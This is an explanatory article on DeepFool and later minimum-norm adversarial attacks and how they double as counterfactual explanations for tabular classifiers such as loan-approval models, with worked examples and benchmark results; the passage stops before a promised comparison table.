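# DeepFool and other minimum-norm adversarial attacks as counterfactual explanations for tabular data

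## Classifiers, decision boundaries and two uses of a small change

DeepFool is an algorithm that takes an input to a classifier, such as a photograph of a whale, and computes a very small change that makes the classifier give a different answer, such as "turtle". *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced it to measure how easily image-recognition systems go wrong. The same computation is relevant when people ask what the smallest change to a case is that would have altered an automated decision about a loan, a job or medical treatment. Such decisions often use tabular data, and a method that works well on photographs can give odd results on a table.

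An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that the classifier changes its decision. A counterfactual explanation is a changed case that gets a different decision, offered to a person as an answer to "what would have had to be different?" The two have almost the same mathematical definition, and understanding either requires a few ideas about how a classifier turns a row of numbers into a decision.

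### Score, gradient and boundary

In a table of loan applications each row is one case, here an applicant, and each column is one feature, such as income or number of late payments. A classifier is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers do this in two steps: they compute a score from the features, then compare the score with a threshold. A toy lender might use

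score = 3 × income − 4 × late payments − 83

with income in thousands of pounds, and approve everyone whose score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and eight late payments scores 90 − 32 − 83 = −25, and the lender refuses the loan.

In practice, a training algorithm fits the numbers 3, 4 and 83 to past cases. A neural network replaces the single line of arithmetic with several layers and may contain millions of fitted numbers, but it still outputs a score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write a two-class classifier as the sign of a score f(x), where x is the list of feature values. With more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest.

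The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases while the others stay fixed. For the toy lender it is (3, −4), because another £1,000 of income adds three points and another late payment subtracts four. The gradient also gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. The toy formula is linear, so every applicant has the same gradient. In a neural network the gradient varies from case to case, so an extra £1,000 may change the score a lot at one income and hardly at all at another. Some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, so its score is flat between jumps, and a method that follows gradients cannot work on it directly.

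The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. For the toy lender, it is every case with a score of exactly zero. An income of £33,000 with four late payments lies on it, as does one of £37,000 with seven. Plotted with one feature on each axis, these cases form a straight line, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. With twenty features, the line becomes a flat surface in twenty-dimensional space, and with a neural network the surface usually bends.

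### How large is a change?

The refused applicant is 25 points short. Earning £3,000 more and having four fewer late payments would make up the difference, since 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. So would having 6.25 fewer late payments on the same income. Which of these changes is smaller depends on the norm, the rule that turns a change in several features into a single number.

| Norm | What it measures | Income +3, late payments −4 | Late payments −6.25 |
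|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 6.25 |
| L2 | Euclidean (straight-line) length | 5 | 6.25 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 | 6.25 |

The two-feature change is smaller under L2 and L-infinity, but the one-feature change is smaller under L0 and L1. L0 is not strictly a norm, because it counts the changed features and doubling a change leaves that count the same. "The smallest change" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a norm, and that choice favours one kind of change. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that researchers use L0 and L1 to get changes in a few features, and L2 and L-infinity to get changes spread over many.

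Tabular data raises two problems that matter little for images. The first is that distances depend on the units of each column. The figures above treat £1,000 and one late payment as equally large steps, but with income in single pounds, the L2 length of the two-feature change would rise from 5 to about 3,000. Pixels all share one scale, but the columns of a table do not, so analysts have to rescale them before measuring distance. Some use the Gower distance, which scales the difference in each feature and averages the results, and which also handles categories such as type of employment. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package for the statistical language R, gives it as an option for tables that mix numbers and categories. The second problem is that many columns accept only certain values. For example, subtracting 6.25 from eight late payments gives 1.75, but the number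 of late payments must be whole.

### The small change as an attack

Researchers first studied small, decision-changing perturbations as a security problem. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004 work on spam filters, where a sender has a motive to alter a message just enough to get it through. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that small perturbations could also change the decisions of networks that recognise images, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". The subject grew after that paper.

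Szegedy and colleagues had expected a network that recognises objects well to keep its correct label for a picture after a tiny alteration, since such a change does not alter what the picture shows. Yet with changes that a viewer can barely see, they made one network label a whole set of different photographs "ostrich". The direction of a change mattered much more than its size. When they added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, about half of the pictures still got the right label. Computed perturbations roughly one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks trained on different data also misclassified some of the altered pictures, so the effect is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one badly trained model. Szegedy and colleagues called the regions containing such pictures blind spots.

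To find an adversarial example they posed an optimisation problem: choose the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier gives x + r a label of the attacker's choice, while every pixel keeps a legal value. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network and settled for an approximation. The definition in *DeepFool* drops the chosen label and asks only for a different one. With k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, it reads

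minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Minimum-norm attacks are algorithms that look for the smallest such change, under L2 or another norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the length of the smallest change the robustness of the classifier at x, so an engineer can measure robustness using the same length that an attacker aims for.

Classifiers remain vulnerable to small adversarial changes. According to NIST, stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences, and the methods it considers most promising reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation. Theoretical work also continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Researchers still usually test attacks on images, but NIST also lists attacks on models that use tabular data, including financial models.

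### The small change as an explanation

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the example of Alice, who applies to a bank for a mortgage. The bank uses a classifier that considers her income, credit score, education and age, and turns her down. If the bank said only that her credit score was too low, she would know part of the reason but not what to do about it. A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different Alice who would get the mortgage, such as one with $10,000 more income or a new master's degree. She can use this advice without knowing how the classifier works, but it holds only if the bank still uses the same classifier when she reapplies.

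The formal version, which goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, looks for a changed case x′ at the smallest distance d from the original that gets the desired decision y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to k(x′) = y′

If we write x′ as x + r, measure distance with the L2 norm, and allow only two classes, "refuse" and "approve", the counterfactual problem is identical to the one in *DeepFool*. In the toy lender example, the refused applicant has one nearest approved case under the L2 norm, with £33,000 and four late payments. This case is the answer for anyone who wants to fool the lender or understand the refusal.

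### Five criteria for a good counterfactual

The nearest case across the decision boundary may not help anyone. Researchers judge counterfactual explanations by several criteria, five of which recur in the literature.

Validity comes first because a changed case must be valid to be a counterfactual. A changed case is target-valid if the classifier gives it the desired decision. For example, with £33,000 and four late payments, the applicant gets the loan. Many papers check only this condition, including *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), which measures validity as the share of refused people for whom a method finds an approved case. A changed case is fully valid if it also meets any stated constraints. If late payments must be whole numbers, the case with 1.75 late payments is target-valid but not fully valid.

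Proximity is closeness to the original under a chosen norm. With eight late payments, the applicant would get the loan on either £39,000 or £80,000, and the lower figure is the better answer. Proximity also keeps irrelevant differences out of the explanation, because the closest approved case changes only what affects the result. Freiesleben imagines an approved case that differs from a refused applicant in gender, which does not affect the result, and in a feature that does. The applicant would read the difference in gender as a reason for the refusal.

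Sparsity measures how few features change. "Earn £9,000 more" changes one, while "earn £3,000 more and have four fewer late payments" changes two. Verma and colleagues give the usual argument for sparsity, that people find shorter explanations easier to understand, and add that changing fewer features can mean a larger change overall. As *NICE* (2021) points out, sparsity is the L0 distance and so a special case of proximity. It is a rough measure because a raise of £100 and a raise of £100,000 count the same.

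A changed case is plausible if it resembles cases that occur in the data. A 23-year-old applicant with twenty years in the same job would be implausible. Plausibility is harder to measure than the other properties because it requires a model of what real cases look like. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) requires a high probability under the distribution that produced the data. *Fair Recourse for All* describes another method, which trains a network to reconstruct real cases and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of implausibility. Plausibility often conflicts with proximity, since the shortest route across the boundary may pass through combinations of values that no applicant has, and a realistic case may be farther away.

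Finally, a counterfactual is actionable if its changes are ones that the person could make or that the rules allow. Some features, such as country of birth, are fixed, and others, such as age, can change in only one direction, so advice to be ten years younger is not actionable. Terminology varies, and the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats plausibility as close to actionability. It is useful to distinguish them because a 40-year-old applicant is plausible, but a 50-year-old cannot become one.

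### Where the attack ends and the explanation begins

Researchers disagree about what separates adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations if the same optimisation problem yields both. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent but differ in meaning. A person can make sense of a change in salary, but not of a faint change in several thousand pixels. On that view, tabular data is well suited to explanations produced by adversarial attacks because its columns already have names that people understand.

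Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same thing. If a classifier never makes a mistake, the picture nearest to a handwritten 3 that it labels 9 really does show a 9. That picture is a counterfactual, but it has not fooled the classifier. He argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly but must be as close to the original as possible. In his loan example, telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan is an explanation. If she gets it by claiming two more pets than she has, that is an attack. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead returns to the older idea that an adversarial change is one that people cannot perceive.

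Neither distinction is easy to apply to tabular data. A changed case can be called misclassified only if somebody knows its correct label, and nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown. Imperceptibility is also hard to apply, because anyone who reads the row can see that the income has gone up by £3,000. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be. These results show how similar the outputs are, but a refused applicant could still find both of them useless.

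The five criteria are a more practical test. The definition in *DeepFool* covers two of them, a different decision and closeness in L2 distance. It doesn't address how many features change, whether the result looks like a real applicant, or whether that applicant could act on it. The definition therefore leaves open when the output of an attack can serve as an explanation.

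## How DeepFool finds a nearby boundary crossing

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, and a short formula gives the nearest point on it. DeepFool extends that formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current point, moving to where this linear approximation would change its decision, and repeating until the network's actual decision changes. This finds the smallest change exactly for a linear classifier, but only an approximation, sometimes a poor one, when the boundary is curved. Later attacks find smaller changes.

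### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the constant. For the toy lender, w is (3, −4) and b is −83. Changing x by r changes the score by w·r, so x + r is on the boundary, where the score is zero, if w·r = −f(x).

Many changes satisfy this condition. To find the shortest one under the L2 norm, split r into a part that runs along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds length but leaves the score where it was, so the shortest change has no such part. It must be a multiple of w, and only one multiple satisfies the condition:

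r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The change is the perpendicular from the case to the boundary, and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

In an invented example, a lender scores applicants on income, debt, years employed and late payments. The analyst has standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a change of 1 is one standard deviation in any column. The weights are (0.8, −0.6, 0.4, −0.2), and one applicant scores −0.6 and is refused. The squared weights add up to 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 1.2, so the formula multiplies every weight by 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5.

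| Feature | Weight | Change to reach the boundary | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.32 |
| Debt | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.18 |
| Years employed | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| Late payments | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.02 |

The effects add up to 0.6, which brings the score to zero. The length of the change is √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.548. If one standard deviation of income is £10,000, the first row means earning £4,000 more.

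A score of exactly zero puts the applicant on the boundary, not past it. DeepFool therefore multiplies its final change by a factor called the overshoot, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set at 1.02. This raises the applicant's score to 0.012 and lengthens the change to about 0.559.

### Repeating the step for a curved classifier

Since a neural network's gradient varies from case to case, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current point, written ∇f(x). With two classes, the algorithm runs as follows:

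1. Compute the score f(xᵢ) and the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at the current point xᵢ, starting from the original case.
2. Linearise: replace the score with the flat function that has the same value and gradient at xᵢ.
3. Take the shortest step to where that flat function is zero, rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².
4. If the classifier still gives the original label at the new point, go back to the start of the loop.
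5. Otherwise, add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

For example, let a classifier with two features have the score f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4, which is negative inside a circle of radius 2 and positive outside it. The gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂). At the point (4, 0) the score is 12 and the gradient is (8, 0), so the step along x₁ is −12/8 = −1.5 and the next point is (2.5, 0). Two more steps lead to (2.05, 0) and (2.0006, 0).

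In exact arithmetic these points would approach the circle forever without crossing it, because the flat function always reaches zero slightly too early on this side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that the loop often converges to a point on the boundary in this way. The overshoot fixes this. After three steps the total change is 1.9994, and lengthening it by 2% takes the point to (1.961, 0), inside the circle. The version of DeepFool in the CleverHans library, which Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, guards against endless small steps with a stopping rule for vanishing updates and a limit on the number of iterations.

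The steps along the horizontal axis are the same as those of Newton's method, a standard way to solve an equation by following tangents. At each step, it subtracts the function's value divided by its slope from the current point, then repeats from the new point. With two classes, DeepFool applies this method to one equation, f(x) = 0, with as many unknowns as there are features. Such an equation usually has infinitely many solutions, which form the decision boundary, so DeepFool takes the shortest step each time. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also describe DeepFool as gradient descent, the usual technique for training neural networks, with a step size set automatically.

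Each step divides by the size of the gradient, so a nearly flat score can send the next point far away. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives conditions under which the two-class loop converges to the boundary. A boundary point must lie close enough to the start, and in that neighbourhood the gradient must not become too small or change too quickly. The point the loop converges to may not be the nearest one on the boundary.

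The result also depends on which score DeepFool uses. Logistic regression, a common method for tabular data, converts a linear score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and a typical rule approves anyone above 0.5. The boundary stays flat, but the probability is a curved function of the features. In the loan example, the score of −0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.354. If an analyst runs DeepFool on the probability minus 0.5 instead of the raw score, the first step has a length of 0.581, which is 6% longer than the exact answer the raw score gives.

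### More than two classes

With several classes, call the original class c. The boundary between c and another class k lies where their two scores are equal, so the relevant quantity is the gap between the scores. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing that gap by the length of the difference between the two gradients:

distance to class k ≈ |fₖ(xᵢ) − f꜀(xᵢ)| / ‖∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f꜀(xᵢ)‖

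DeepFool then picks the class with the smallest estimated distance and takes the perpendicular step to that linearised boundary. For linear scores, the region with the original label has flat sides, and this rule finds the nearest side exactly. For a neural network the sides are curved, so DeepFool recomputes all the distances at every iteration and may step towards a different class each time. It stops as soon as the label changes to any other class.

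The class with the nearest boundary is often not the one with the second-highest score. Suppose a lender's model scores one applicant 2.0 for "refuse", 1.5 for "refer to staff" and 1.1 for "approve". The score gaps from "refuse" are 0.5 to "refer" and 0.9 to "approve". If the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 0.5 and 1.5, dividing the gaps by these lengths gives estimated distances of 1.0 and 0.6, so DeepFool steps toward the approval boundary.

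With other gradients, DeepFool would have moved toward a referral, and the user could not have prevented this. Papernot and colleagues note that DeepFool, unlike most attacks in their library, does not let the user choose which class to reach. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants a wrong label, but an applicant who asks how to get approved needs a specific label. The limitation does not apply when there are only two classes.

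DeepFool is fairly easy to adapt to target a chosen class. At every step, the algorithm can use the score gap and gradient difference for that class instead of searching for the nearest one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested a change of this kind in SuperDeepFool, their improved version of DeepFool, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The targeted version reached the chosen class for 98.2% of the images. The median change had an L2 length of 0.22, compared with 0.11 when any other class was acceptable. They could not explain the failures and left them for later work.

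### Why the result may not be the nearest crossing

DeepFool is a greedy algorithm that takes the shortest next step without considering the whole route. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stated that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, although they believed its results came close.

DeepFool can step past the nearest crossing, as the circular boundary shows. This time the search starts inside the circle, at (1, 0), where the score is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0). The step is 3/2 = 1.5, which lands at (2.5, 0). The label has changed, so the loop stops, although another Newton step would have moved the point back to (2.05, 0). The circle crosses the axis at (2, 0), so a change of 1.0 would have been enough. DeepFool's change is 50% too long, and the overshoot then lengthens it further.

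One repair is to search back along the straight line between the original case and the result, testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the crossing, and repeating. Between 1 and 2.5 the midpoint is 1.75, which is still inside the circle, so the crossing lies between 1.75 and 2.5. The next midpoints are 2.125, 1.9375 and 2.03125. After four rounds the change is down to about 1.03, and each round takes one call to the classifier and no gradients. This is worth doing for an explanation, because an applicant given too large a change would be held to a higher standard than the lender applies.

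Searching back shortens the change but cannot correct its direction. On the circle the direction was already right, because the shortest way out from any point except the centre runs straight away from the centre. In an oval, the shortest way out usually runs in a different direction. Let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, whose boundary is twice as wide as it is tall, and start at (1, 0.25). The gradient there is (2, 2), so DeepFool moves diagonally and lands at about (1.69, 0.94), a change of 0.972. Searching back along the diagonal reduces this to 0.626, which is still 7% longer than necessary, because the nearest boundary point, at about (1.21, 0.80), is only 0.585 away in a steeper direction.

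Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both errors in real image classifiers. The smallest change that alters the label ends on the boundary, so shrinking it at all should restore the original label. When they shrank DeepFool's changes to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the share that still fooled the network did not drop sharply until the changes were down to about 90% of their full length. The 2% overshoot is too small to explain this.

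The smallest change must also meet the boundary at a right angle, so it must be parallel to the gradient at that point. The cosine of the angle between the change and that gradient is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. For DeepFool's changes, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger modern ones. The flat approximation at the original image evidently gives little information about the boundary's direction in those two networks.

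The search back cut the size of DeepFool's changes from 0.19 to 0.16 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and by 15 to 19% on three networks trained to resist attacks. SuperDeepFool, which also corrects the direction, reached 0.09 on the ordinary network, so the wrong direction had added more to the size of the changes there than stopping too late had.

### The tests of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the two main attacks of the time. One was the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find adversarial images. The other was the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and moves every pixel up or down by the same step size, depending on the gradient's sign. For each network, the researchers chose the smallest step size that made it misclassify 90% of the images.

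The experiments used six networks and three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (large photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the average L2 length of the change as a percentage of the image's L2 length, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network and images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 100% (0.02 s) | 25% (over 4 s) |
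| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% (0.05 s) | 39% (0.01 s) | 12% (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 12% (0.18 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% (0.22 s) | 13% (0.05 s) | 3.9% (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% (0.51 s) | 3.5% (0.05 s) | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.80 s) | 4.7% (0.08 s) | not tested |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its changes were 4 to 23% shorter than those from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and it ran more than thirty times faster. The gap to the fast gradient sign method was much larger, partly because that method used one step size for all the images, so an image that needed only a slight change got as large a change as a difficult one. The gap narrowed when the researchers instead measured the largest change to any pixel and adapted DeepFool to that norm. On the four smaller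 networks, the fast gradient sign method's changes were then 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's.

The researchers also trained the four smaller networks for five more rounds on altered images, to show that the size of the change matters for engineering. With DeepFool's images, robustness rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network, and the error rate on ordinary test images fell slightly in all four. With images from the fast gradient sign method, the error rate rose, from 1% to 4.4% for LeNet on MNIST. They explained that oversized changes can alter what a picture really shows. To test this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's changes before training, which lowered robustness, and they show a handwritten 1 that starts to look like a 7 as the change grows. However, they also used DeepFool to measure robustness, so a network trained on its images may have learned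 to resist this attack in particular.

### Later minimum-norm attacks

Compared with later attacks, DeepFool is fast but inaccurate. Some of these attacks use general-purpose optimisation instead of DeepFool's geometry. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the length of the change and a penalty for keeping the old label, and searches for the best weight. DDN sets a length for the change, adjusts that length according to whether the attack succeeds, and updates the direction separately. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this idea to other norms, and ALMA uses a technique from constrained optimisation to handle the condition that the label must change.

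FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is more similar to DeepFool because it also projects onto a linearised boundary. Unlike DeepFool, which measures each step from the current point, FAB keeps pulling the result back towards the original image.

SuperDeepFool adds one operation to DeepFool. Once DeepFool has found a point x̃ with a different label, the algorithm computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the total change that runs along it. If w is that gradient and x₀ the original case, the new point is

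x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²) w

The algorithm projects DeepFool's change onto the gradient at the landing point, because the smallest change that reaches the boundary must run parallel to the gradient there. If the new point has the original label, the algorithm runs DeepFool again from that point. At the end, it searches back along the line toward the original input. In the oval example, the gradient at DeepFool's landing point is (3.375, 7.5), much steeper than the diagonal. Projecting onto this gradient and then searching back gives a change of 0.586, very close to the minimum of 0.585.

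Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks on ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the median L2 length of the change and the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, length | CIFAR-10, gradients | ImageNet, length | ImageNet, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
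| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

DeepFool's changes are two to three times as long as those of most other attacks. The difference is larger on some networks with strong defences. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, DeepFool's median change was 5.31, compared with 1.26 for ALMA and 1.37 for SuperDeepFool, and DeepFool failed on more than 6% of the images.

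Such errors can mislead an engineer who uses DeepFool to measure robustness. The same researchers trained a network with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. With max-pooling, DeepFool's estimate of the smallest change needed more than doubled, from 0.40 to 0.90, while SuperDeepFool's estimate rose from 0.16 to 0.21. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had similarly criticized the fast gradient sign method for exaggerating the benefits of training on altered images.

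In a broader comparison, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks for *AttackBench*, with a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by how close its changes came in size to the smallest any attack had found, with 100% meaning it matched the smallest on every image. On five CIFAR-10 networks under L2, DDN averaged 92.9% and FMN 90.8%. The best DeepFool implementation in their ranking averaged 40.6%, placing it among the five worst attacks.

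One network lowers that average considerably. Its defence obfuscates gradients, making them a poor guide to how the network's output behaves, and DeepFool reached about 1% on it. FAB also reached about 1% there but did well elsewhere, so the problem seems to be that both attacks rely on a linearised boundary. Without this network, DeepFool's average rises to about 50% and DDN's to about 95%. DeepFool reached only 27% on one of the other defended networks.

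DeepFool was faster, however. On the undefended network it took 21 seconds and about 80 gradient computations per image, while DDN took 262 seconds and about 1,000. Results also depended on the implementation. Another library's version of DeepFool, in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, used all 2,000 allowed passes on that network but scored 48%, compared with 67% for the better implementation.

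Both comparisons come from researchers who have developed attacks themselves. The *AttackBench* team includes developers of DDN, FMN and ALMA, and one of DeepFool's inventors co-wrote *SuperDeepFool*. Both teams still found that DeepFool is fast but makes larger changes than necessary, so that finding is fairly reliable. SuperDeepFool's lead is less certain because the *AttackBench* team did not test it.

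All these tests used image classifiers, for which a thousand gradient computations can take a long time. A classifier for a table with twenty columns is usually much smaller, so an analyst explaining one refusal probably has time for a slower attack, or at least a search back along the line.

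## Why an attack was taken up as an explanation method

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Two years after it appeared, Wachter and colleagues, who wanted to explain automated decisions to the people affected, noticed that it already solved a version of their problem. They called such a change "a counterfactual by a different name" and wrote that, with the right measure of distance, it leads to the closest possible world in which the classifier decides differently.

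Wachter and colleagues were writing about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which they read as containing no legally binding right to an explanation. Companies also had reasons to keep their algorithms private, including trade secrets and the fear that applicants would game the system. Even full disclosure would help few people. A small network that the researchers trained on law-school data had 941 weights, and a layperson could learn nothing from a list of them.

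Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and get a different result next time. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that she was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted on £45,000. She can use this information without knowing anything about the classifier, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how it works.

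At the time, most methods for explaining a classifier fitted a simple model to imitate it around a single case. Wachter and colleagues objected that such a model loses accuracy as it is made simpler or covers a wider range of cases. Nobody had studied how to convey those limits to a lay audience.

Attacks offered a fast way to compute counterfactuals. They follow the gradient, so each step can move all the features in a useful direction instead of trying combinations one at a time. Attackers had already used this approach on some of the largest image classifiers, and Wachter and colleagues expected many of the techniques to carry over directly to counterfactuals.

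### A search that works like training in reverse

When engineers train a network, they hold the data fixed and adjust the weights until the error is small. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the case. With s for the score that the changed case should get, their search minimises

c (f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalizes missing the target score, d is the distance from the original case, and c sets the balance between the two. If c is small, the search stays near the original and misses the target. The user then raises c and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

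Any optimiser that can train the network can also run this search. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a common form of gradient descent. The search can stop at a changed case that is better than any nearby alternative but not the best overall, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can also be useful because they may show the applicant different routes to approval. DeepFool, by contrast, always starts from the original case and returns a single answer.

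The formula works with any distance. They suggested a default L1 distance that divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. A large change in a feature that varies widely therefore adds little to the distance. They preferred L1 partly because they disliked how attacks spread many small changes over the input.

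### The same answer for a linear score

Pawelczyk and colleagues, who published their comparison of attacks and counterfactual methods in 2022, used the squared L2 distance and put the weight on the distance instead of the score. If δ is the change to the case, the problem becomes

minimise (f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

Here λ is 1/c, so the user must lower λ to get closer to the target. (The paper describes λ as increasing, which in this version of the formula would pull the answer back towards the original case.)

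For a linear score the solution takes a few lines. As in DeepFool's formula, the best change is a multiple of the weights, δ = tw, so the quantity to minimise is

(t‖w‖² − (s − f(x)))² + λt²‖w‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t(λ + ‖w‖²) = s − f(x), and so

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

For a linear classifier f with weights w, DeepFool's step is −f(x) w / ‖w‖². The counterfactual method's formula gives the same step when its target score s is 0, the score on the decision boundary, and the weight λ on its distance penalty tends to 0.

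When s is 0 and λ is above zero, the search stops short of the boundary. In the loan example, the applicant scores −0.6, the squared weights add up to 1.2, and one standard deviation of income is £10,000. The table shows where the search ends for three values of λ.

| λ | Extra income | Length of the change | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £1,140 | 0.156 | −0.429 |
| 0.3 | £3,200 | 0.438 | −0.120 |
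| 0.03 | £3,900 | 0.534 | −0.015 |
| DeepFool, before the overshoot | £4,000 | 0.548 | 0 |

All four changes point in the same direction and differ only in length, but an applicant who followed any of the first three would be refused again. To avoid this, the user can lower λ further or aim past the boundary. With λ at 0.3 and a target score of 0.15, the formula multiplies the weights by 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, as DeepFool does. This kind of counterfactual search therefore needs to check that the decision has changed, which DeepFool does at every step.

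Neural networks have no such formula. DeepFool jumps to where a linear approximation of the network equals zero, while Adam takes many smaller steps, and the two may reach different parts of a curved boundary.

### How similar the outputs are on real tables

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three pairs of methods: the search above, which they call SCFE, with DeepFool; SCFE with the Carlini–Wagner attack; and a counterfactual method called C-CHVAE with an attack called NAE (natural adversarial example). C-CHVAE and NAE both use a network trained to generate realistic cases. They compress a case into a short code, look for a small change to the code that alters the decision, and expand the result into a full case. If both use the same network and C-CHVAE is allowed to change every feature, they solve the same problem.

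For SCFE and DeepFool, the researchers proved an upper bound on the distance between the two changed cases:

‖x_SCFE − x_DF‖ ≤ ‖(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) (s − f(x))/λ + I f(x)/‖w‖²‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and wwᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of weights. The size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound assumes that the score is linear, at least near the original case, and that SCFE uses the L2 distance.

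The bound is loose. In the loan example with λ at 0.3 and s at 0, it allows the two cases to be up to 1.64 apart, but the actual distance is 0.11. With λ at 0.03, the actual distance falls to 0.013 while the bound rises to about 21, because it allows for stretching at right angles to w, a direction in which neither method moves. The proof that the methods coincide as λ tends to 0 therefore depends on the two formulas for the change, and the bound adds little to it. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that no pair of results broke the bound in their experiments, but results could differ considerably and still satisfy it.

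The experiments themselves are more informative. They used three public datasets:

- Adult, with 48,842 people, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year
- COMPAS, with 10,000 defendants, where it predicts whether to release someone on bail
- German Credit, with 1,000 applications, where it predicts whether someone qualifies for credit

The researchers turned categories into yes-or-no columns and rescaled all columns to between 0 and 1. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with three hidden layers. They then looked for changes that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and let the methods alter any feature.

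To compare two methods, they ranked the features by how each method changed them and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the averages for two of the datasets.

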